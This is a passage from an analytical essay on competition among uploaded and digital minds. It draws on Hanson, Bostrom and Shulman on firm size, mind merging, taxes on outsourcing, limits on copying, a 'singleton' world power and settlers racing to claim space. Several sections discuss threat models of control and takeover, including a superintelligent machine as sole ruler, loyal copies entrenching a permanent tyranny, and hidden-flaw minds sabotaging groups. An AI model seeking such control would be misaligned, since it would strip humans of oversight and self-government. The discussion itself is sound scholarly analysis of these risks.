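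If all the workers shared the chief executive's aims, almost all of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one system shouldn't control the whole economy. He thinks some countries might put all their productive resources under one system and outcompete countries that refused.

Copies with identical goals would still have to tell each other what they were doing, like the fifty lawyers working on one contract. Suppose a company has fixed costs of *F* a year and each worker adds *c* to the yearly cost of coordinating every worker. With *n* workers, the cost per worker is

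*F*/*n* + *cn*

which is lowest when *n* = √(*F*/*c*). If *F* is $1 million and *c* is one cent, the best size is 10,000 workers. If half the coordination costs came from conflicting goals and shared goals removed them, the best size would rise only to about 14,100. If shared goals removed 99 per cent of the costs, it would rise to 100,000. The best size would become unlimited only if *c* fell to zero.

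The formula assumes that costs rise in a particular way, and uploads might have enormous fixed costs for training and experiments, which would favour larger groups. Still, the formula fits Hanson's expectation of somewhat larger organisations better than Dai's single controller, unless nearly all coordination costs come from conflicting goals. A superorganism could avoid the limit and grow very large by splitting into divisions that traded with each other like separate companies, but it would then rely on prices and trade for most of its coordination, much as Hanson recommends.

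### Joining minds directly

Copies might be able to merge into one mind. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider connecting two brains until each can consciously use what the other knows. In a human brain, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves. When surgeons cut these fibres, the result resembles two minds with separate knowledge and attention, so Sotala and Valpola suggest that adding a similar number of connections between two brains might have the opposite effect.

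Electrodes in living brains fall several orders of magnitude short of that number. If Albert and Bob were uploads on the same computer, connecting a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's might be no harder than connecting two neurons within either brain. Both would still have to learn what the new signals meant. Sotala and Valpola estimate that a living brain would need days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. Uploads that needed a subjective year to join would finish in less than nine hours at a thousand times human speed.

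An economist and a physicist who merged minds could notice connections between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also stop members of a group from leaving the work to each other, because their individual and collective goals could become the same. Hanson mentions merging in *The Age of Em* only as a variation on his main scenario, but it could answer his objection that copies can't combine what they learn.

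Sotala and Valpola propose that a mind with several streams of thought could share memories among them by combining the changes each stream makes to the connections between neurons. Copies of one lawyer would suit this method because every connection in one copy initially has a counterpart in the others. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that companies of AI copies will pool the practical knowledge of millions of copies without losing any of it. Nobody has done this with emulated brains, and the result might be nonsense if one copy had learned to trust a client and another had learned not to.

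Joining with strangers would be more dangerous than joining with copies of oneself. An enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join and damage a group. Honest partners could discover a disagreement too late, as when two communists join and find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Copies of one person have fewer secrets from each other, so joining would probably begin within lineages.

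Minds with different goals could still join as a kind of alliance. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might join one devoted to Sweden's, since helping both countries is fairly easy, and the resulting mind would pursue both aims. Sotala and Valpola argue that neither side could then betray the other. This protection may be limited, because they also say that joining could produce entirely new preferences and that joined minds might later want to separate.

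If joining brought large benefits, uploads who didn't care about keeping a separate identity would multiply. Sotala and Valpola compare the possible outcome to the way bacteria take in useful genes from each other without preserving a genetic identity. Groups of joined minds might eventually share nearly all their memories and differ only in their ultimate goals. This would require memories to move between minds without bringing goals along, the kind of separation Hanson doubts. If he is right, groups that traded memories would become more alike in their goals too. Either way, very little would resemble any one original person for long.

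The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, asks how connected minds would upset the usual thinking about what people owe to separate individuals. The law would face similar questions. If Albert and Bob become one mind, a court might have to decide whether the merged mind must honor Albert's contracts, and who must honor the merged mind's own contracts if it later splits in two.

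## Whether less competitive minds could survive

Minds can lose a competition and still survive. Bostrom describes two ways that eudaemonic agents, his term for conscious minds with interests beyond work, could lose to more efficient ones. They might lose everything they own and die out, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while their share of the population and of all wealth kept falling.

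Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent on it each period. One saves all its income, while the other spends four fifths of its income on friends, music and leisure, so its wealth grows by only 1 per cent each period. After 100 periods, the second group has 2.7 times its original wealth and can spend 2.7 times as much as it did at the start. But it holds only 2 per cent of the total wealth, because the savers' wealth has grown 131-fold.

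The second group is better off only if prices hold steady. If the rent on compute rose by 2 per cent a period, 2.7 times the money would pay for only 37 per cent as much compute. A group that rented its machines would then have to switch off most of its members, even though it had grown richer every period. A group that owned its machines and a source of power would avoid this.

Bostrom thinks even a comfortable decline would be a disaster, because the fast growers would use up matter and energy that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He grants that strict property rights might limit the loss to resources the eudaemonic agents never owned. He also cares more about the total these agents hold than about their share, and trading with efficient minds that feel nothing could increase that total. If the slower group in the example had grown alone by only half a per cent a period,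 it would have ended up 1.6 times as rich and owned everything. By Bostrom's measure, 2 per cent of the larger economy is the better result, at least until the faster group takes something the slower one would later have needed.

### Living on property

In 1994 Hanson advised people who didn't want to be copied in large numbers to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". They would live on capital instead of wages, and might live more or less forever if they uploaded without copying themselves. This would work only if a vast population of poorer uploads kept respecting their property.

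Hanson thinks less competitive minds could probably survive. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely do. Short people could band together to kill all the tall people, for example, but that might lead to attacks on other groups, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities and their rulers, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wants uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warns against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

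Friendship may be the weaker half of this argument, because an upload running at a thousand times human speed would wait almost seventeen subjective hours for a human to finish a one-minute remark. The fear of being next would be a stronger protection, since many uploads would also own property. But that fear depends on there being no obvious place for seizures to stop, and the line between uploads and people who never uploaded is a very obvious one. A leisured upload who looked like any other investor would be harder to single out.

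Uploads' speed also makes human owners' property less secure, because a thousand subjective years of upload politics would pass in one calendar year. If the chance of confiscation were 0.1 per cent in each subjective year, human owners would have a 37 per cent chance of still holding their property at the end of the calendar year.

### Why the market might not protect them

Bostrom considers the view that no special protection is needed. Governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves, because people who value enjoyment pay for it. Eudaemonic agents could likewise decide for themselves how much to spend on living well and how much to invest. He gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

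Bostrom first doubts that property would be safe. Powerful competitors might take it in a coup or in a long series of small raids, or they might persuade a government to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects them to lose more than they gain.

Even a general war might not wipe out the eudaemonic agents. Each side would recruit whoever was useful, so the war would probably not set eudaemonic agents against everyone else. Unlike plants and animals competing for the same ground, advanced minds could make treaties, and Bostrom suggests that they might use mind-scanning and control over their own motives to prove that they would never change sides. Suppose two coalitions each hold 49 per cent of all resources and the eudaemonic agents hold the other 2 per cent. Either coalition would offer generous terms to an ally that could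 decide the outcome. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side would be permanently safe, because the winners would be unable to break their promise to protect them.

Those who joined the losing side might lose everything, and Bostrom's argument assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone. The slower group would also get a better bargain by joining a coalition early. At the growth rates in the first example, its share would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.002 per cent in another 180 periods, and by then its joining would make little difference to a coalition.

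Bostrom also worries that the owners themselves may change. If in each period 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents lost interest in everything except growth, while 0.1 per cent of the others changed in the opposite direction, the eudaemonic share would settle at one eleventh even if both types grew equally fast. To prevent this, Bostrom suggests "safety pacts". Before an upload changes her mind's design, she gives people she trusts the power to reverse the change if they think she wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. She could also give this power to a copy of herself from before the change. The copy would notice a sudden change better than a slow one, because over three subjective centuries it would change too, unless it spent nearly all that time switched off.

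His remaining doubt concerns people who want others to live well in the distant future. Suppose a million people would each like a eudaemonic population to survive, and every dollar given to a fund for this would be worth $10 to them in total. Each person's share of that benefit would be only a thousandth of a cent, so nobody gives and the fund stays empty. This problem seems less serious than theft or changing values, because people don't need a fund to pursue what they enjoy themselves, such as music. It matters mainly for a future that they don't expect to see.

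### Changing what pays

A society could try to prevent ruthless competitors from appearing. Exact copying might help, since an owner can check each upload against the original before running it. Engineers could also encrypt a replicator's instructions so that a random change would almost certainly make the replicator fail.

Even a perfectly copied mind would learn, encounter new ideas and acquire new abilities, and Bostrom points out that any of these could turn it into a ruthless competitor. Preventing that might require a society that allowed no experiments and no personal change, which he considers undesirable. It would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves, give up leisure and outsource their thinking if it helped them multiply, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would reserve prevention for clear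 dangers, for example by outlawing the creation of powerful artificial intelligence whose goals are hostile to human values.

His main proposal is to change which types of mind do well. Laws and other people's attitudes already affect who prospers, so he doesn't regard this as artificially supporting the weak. Suppose a complete mind needs 100 units of compute to do a job, and a mind that has outsourced some of its abilities needs 80. At $1 a unit, the complete mind costs $20 more. A ban on outsourcing would protect it but waste compute in every job where outsourcing helps. A $20 tax on each mind that outsources would make the two cost the same in this job, and employers would still choose the outsourcing mind wherever it saved more than $20.

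The tax could be much lower if the government used the money to subsidize complete minds. If complete minds do one job in ten, a $2 tax on each of the other nine workers funds an $18 subsidy, and both kinds of worker cost $82 to hire. If complete minds did half the jobs, the tax would have to be $10. Protecting a small niche is therefore cheap, but filling the whole economy with complete minds would cost almost as much as a ban. A limited subsidy fits Bostrom's aim, since he thinks many non-eudaemonic minds would be harmless or useful and wants to restrain only those that reduce the room for eudaemonic ones.

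The government would have to know which minds qualified for a subsidy. It could probably measure how much of its thinking a mind buys from others, but not whether the mind enjoys music or only claims to. If a mind could lose consciousness without behaving differently, a subsidy for conscious minds would also go to unconscious ones that claimed to be conscious. These might even outcompete conscious minds for the subsidy if they needed less compute.

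In his debate with Hanson, Hughes proposed rules that would be easier to check. He would limit everyone to a fifty-hour week, outlaw drugs and chips that make workers loyal, and require every upload to spend at least 30 per cent of its processing on unpaid personal enrichment. The last rule would raise the compute needed for each unit of work by 43 per cent, but no business would gain an advantage over another if it applied to all of them. The rule would not ensure that uploads used the time for enrichment, since an upload that cared only about work could spend its 30 per cent planning the next day's tasks.

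### Limits on copying

Taxes and working hours do little for minds that can't afford to run at all. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if a government guaranteed every mind an income, rapid copying would soon exhaust the money. Suppose a fund pays $10,000 a year to each of ten billion humans. If a trillion uploads then claim an equal payment, everyone gets $99, which might be plenty for an upload but is too little to keep a human alive. If the fund's goal is to buy as much life as possible, there is even less reason to pay humans. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as many months of life.

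They think humans would accept limits on reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, so similar limits might be fair for digital minds. A government might require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond large enough to support it. If an upload's hardware cost $1 a year and investments paid 5 per cent, a bond of $20 would support it for ever. No copy would then face deletion for lack of work. However, the lineages that saved most would still make most of the copies, so selection would continue.

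The government could also issue a fixed number of permits. If it gave them to lineages in proportion to their present size and banned sales, no lineage could grow relative to the others. This would protect the existing mixture of minds, including its worst members, and keep out newcomers who might have been better. If lineages could sell their permits, the best savers would gradually buy them up.

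Votes raise the same difficulty as income. If each copy can vote, a lineage that can afford a million copies gets a million votes, and a large enough majority could rewrite the property laws that protect everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an upload might have to share a single vote with all its copies. That would make it harder to buy an election, but the copies might reasonably object that they had become separate people with separate interests.

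Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being out of the same resources. Humans would receive 0.01 per cent of all resources and the digital minds the rest. If total resources grew a millionfold, humans would have a hundred times everything they have today, and the digital minds would lose very little by sharing. The same arithmetic would apply to a eudaemonic minority of uploads. Making the arrangement last would be hard when one side is so much larger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, but are uncertain whether it would be acceptable to design someone's preferences to ensure her consent.

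### Why one power might be necessary

All these measures slow economic growth, so a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies. One lets its uploads enjoy themselves and doubles its output every four weeks, while the other doesn't and doubles its output every three. After a year the second economy is about twenty times as large as the first. The first country could foresee this and might drop its protections well before the year ended. Bostrom expects that anticipating selection would produce its effects long before selection itself did.

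He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It would have no outside rivals to overtake it while it spent resources on making life worth living. Hanson (2003) agreed at least in part, writing in a mailing-list message that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. Hanson was arguing that advanced life would spread and was not recommending such control.

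Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a moral code so widely held that people enforce it themselves. A singleton could do little beyond protecting its constitution and leave people free to experiment, because it could intervene later if an experiment became dangerous. Bostrom sees some hope for a singleton in the long trend towards larger political units, which he thinks a series of disasters might speed up. The trend seems weak evidence that one will form, since only the step from a few great powers to one leaves no outside power to keep the remaining one in check.

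An agreement between powers would need some way to catch cheats, and Shulman proposes using saved copies as inspectors. Suppose two countries, each run by copies of one loyal upload, want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. They form a team with one upload from each country and run it inside a program that protects the members from tampering and whose code everybody can read. The team inspects factories and computers in both countries. Either member can raise the alarm alone, but otherwise the team can send only public messages too short to hide secret information. After each inspection the countries return the team to its saved state, so it remembers nothing it could use to help an attacker. Shulman thinks adding more countries to such a scheme could eventually produce a singleton.

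The scheme solves a problem with human inspectors, who remember what they've seen when they go home. But forgetting would make it hard to recognise a violation that became visible only over several visits. The countries would also have to trust the machine that runs the inspectors, because publishing a program doesn't prove that a particular computer is running it unaltered. Inspection would also take compute. Shulman imagines that a state might assign a loyal copy to each of the other residents, which would use half of all compute if each watcher used as much as the resident it watched. Watching each resident for one day in every hundred would use only about 1 per cent, but it would leave a cheat unwatched for the other ninety-nine.

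Rival lineages inside a singleton would still compete for influence over its taxes and quotas, because a small change in those rules could be worth more to them than years of better work. Bostrom says that a singleton must regulate its internal affairs so that no challenger can arise. His worry about competitors capturing a government would still apply, but there would be only one government to capture.

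### A tyranny that never ends

The same tools could keep a terrible government in power. Shulman writes that saved copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force whose members all held the same views and never changed them. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. Past dictators eventually died and had to rely on soldiers who might refuse to fire, but an uploaded dictator with uploaded soldiers might face neither limit. Shulman thinks superorganisms make a singleton easier to create, which lowers the risk from unrestrained competition but raises the risk of a singleton with bad values.

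In the conclusion of his paper, Bostrom concedes that a singleton might increase some risks, such as that of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent, while reducing others. He separates the question of whether anyone should promote a singleton now from the question of whether one is the only way to avert disaster in the end. He also doesn't claim to know that disaster would happen without one.

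Hughes praised Bostrom's essay for going beyond forecasting to ask what people could do, but he expected most people to reject rule by a despot or a superintelligent machine and to doubt that a shared moral code would stop defectors. Another participant in the debate suggested that a friendly artificial intelligence might divide the world into regions and stop them from interfering with each other. Hughes answered that such a machine would be a benevolent monarch if people couldn't replace it, and part of a democratic world government if they could.

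A singleton could become a lasting tyranny, and unrestrained competition could destroy everything worth having. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a singleton is the better choice when the risk of tyranny under it is lower than the risk of destruction under competition. Nobody has a good estimate of either risk, and a singleton that tortured its subjects could be much worse than an economy in which nobody felt anything.

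The protection is also difficult to separate from the danger. If citizens could easily overthrow a singleton, ambitious competitors could probably do it too. A singleton limited to very few powers, perhaps enforcing property rights and restrictions on copying, would be less frightening, and Shulman's mixed teams would make it harder for one lineage to take control in secret. But a government able to inspect every computer that could run an upload could also enforce many other rules, and its citizens would be relying on it not to do so.

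### The race for unclaimed space

Property rights protect only what somebody already owns, and nobody owns the resources of other stars yet. People on Earth would also find it hard to enforce a claim against a spacecraft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what settlers would do if each star went to whoever arrived first.

In the model, settlers send "seeds" to "oases", which are stars or other places where resources are concentrated. A seed that lands safely builds up an economy and then launches seeds of its own. Let *R* be the resources a colony can spend on seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. While there are plenty of empty oases ahead, each colony founds on average

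*G* = *R*/(*CA*)

new colonies. Suppose *G* were 2 at the leading edge. Some settlers could then launch a little sooner or fly a little further, lose more seeds and still increase in number. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until *G* falls to 1, when settlers have converted everything they can spare into speed. A colony might then launch a million seeds, of which only one would found another colony.

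Small indulgences add up to a large disadvantage in such a race. Suppose each generation of a lineage spends thirty years at an oasis and then flies 10 light-years at half the speed of light, so the lineage advances 10 light-years every fifty years. A rival that saves one year at each oasis by doing without gardens and concerts covers the same distance in forty-nine years. After 100,000 years the rival is about 400 light-years ahead and has had first choice of every oasis on the way.

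Hanson finds that a colony should at first put all its output into growth. When its growth rate falls to the rate at which delay reduces the value of a seed, the colony should turn all its capital into seeds, which is what he means by burning the commons. But settlers have no reason to stop at an oasis that yields its resources slowly, so the model allows large quiet regions full of unused resources behind the frontier. Less hurried minds could live on these resources, if any such minds remained.

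*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes the same settlers. They devote few resources to luxuries, though Hanson thinks they could still find happiness and nobility in their lives. Those of our descendants who stayed near the centre might build mansions or turn clouds of gas into sculpture. Hanson sees at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

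He also explains that while the economy around the Sun is still growing fast, a central government can send later and better-equipped expeditions to overtake settlers who break the rules. As growth slows and technology stops improving, the settlers with the greatest head start move out of its reach. A singleton that wanted to prevent the race would therefore have to act before then. Bostrom suggests that it could postpone settlement until it knew how to build settlers with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to any settlers they built.

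Hanson's model relies on short journeys and many generations. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts it with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and so leaves less opportunity for selection. A journey of ten billion light-years takes a billion generations if each hop is 10 light-years, but only a thousand if each is 10 million. If one type left a millionth more descendants in each generation, it would take over completely in the first case and gain only 0.1 per cent in the second. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably fly even a million light-years in one voyage. If that is wrong, the frontier might have little effect on what settlers want.

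When Hanson first circulated the idea, Wei Dai objected on a mailing list that competitive pressure might apply only at the borders between competing regions. Each region could concentrate its resources there and leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson doubted the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

### Travelling fast with other goals

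Shulman replied to the frontier model in 2012 with a version of the patient saver's strategy. He argued that a civilisation that wants to create happy people can race as hard as one that wants only to expand, because its seeds need only carry an instruction about what to do at the end.

He estimated that this would be almost no disadvantage. A seed would need a huge store of technical and astronomical data, and the extra instruction might lengthen that data by one part in a billion. Since the data would make up only a small part of the seed's mass, the instruction might slow the seed by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the civilisation that wanted happy people would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would have a far larger effect.

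The race would also end, because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast for anyone to reach them, leaving settlers a limited region. As that region fills up, burning resources for extra speed gains less and less, and settlers who want the last resources for something else have no reason to burn them. If settlers burned everything in the inner nine tenths of the distance they could travel and nothing in the last tenth, that outer layer would still contain 27 per cent of all the resources within reach, assuming they were spread evenly.

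Hanson accepted that the strategy could work for a civilisation that controlled much of the early frontier, but thought it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a machine than to find a person who has enough of it.

This answer suits machines with separately written goals better than it suits uploads. If Hanson is right that a human brain has no small file of values that engineers could copy separately, a written instruction isn't enough, because an upload that wakes at each oasis and works there for thirty years may stop wanting to follow it. The seed could instead carry a saved upload that stays off until the race is over. At about 10,000 terabytes, one saved mind would add a thousandth to a store of ten exabytes (ten million terabytes), a million times more than Shulman allowed for an instruction. By the same reckoning,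 the seed would fall 10,000 light-years behind over ten billion, only about a tenth of the width of our galaxy. The civilisation could also send its saved minds later as radio signals, if the machines at the other end were still willing to receive them.

### When selection would stop

Once settlers have claimed everything within reach, a group can grow only by taking resources from others or buying them. A leisured lineage that spends exactly its income and never sells its machines could then keep its share of the total indefinitely, however hard its neighbours work. During the growth period, the same behaviour would have reduced its share to almost nothing. The share each type keeps might therefore depend on what it held when growth ended, and a lineage that wanted leisure would do best to wait until then.

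This would last only if owners could defend their claims. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can hold off invading seeds with far fewer resources than the invasion would take, although he allows that long-range weapons might destroy it. Owners can relax if defence takes few resources, but if attack takes few, they have to match whatever their most aggressive neighbour commits, and selection continues through war.

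Goals would also have to survive copying. Bostrom suggests that safety standards for reproduction should improve along with technology, so that the chance of a defector approaches zero. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the chance per generation falls. If it stays at 0.1 per cent, a defector is more likely than not to appear within 700 generations. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves each generation, the total chance never reaches 0.2 per cent. If it instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value, a defector will eventually appear, though the total chance is still only about 1.4 per cent after a million generations.

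A single defector would do much less damage in a full universe than in an empty one. At the frontier, a mind that cared only about speed could found a lineage that outran all others. If the same mind were surrounded by owners who could defend themselves, it might never control more than the machines it started with.

Selection could continue inside each owner's property. If an owner lets the uploads on her machines copy themselves freely and compete for processing time, the thriftiest and most driven will spread there, as they would have in the wider economy. She could prevent this with her own taxes or quotas, and she would no longer fall behind her neighbours as a result, since they could neither outgrow nor invade her. Bostrom's argument that only a singleton can sustain such policies applies only while rivals can turn higher output into more territory or power. After that, many separate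 owners could each keep the kind of minds they liked, and a bad ruler would control only one small part of the universe. Minds that cared about more than growth would first have to survive until then and still own property.
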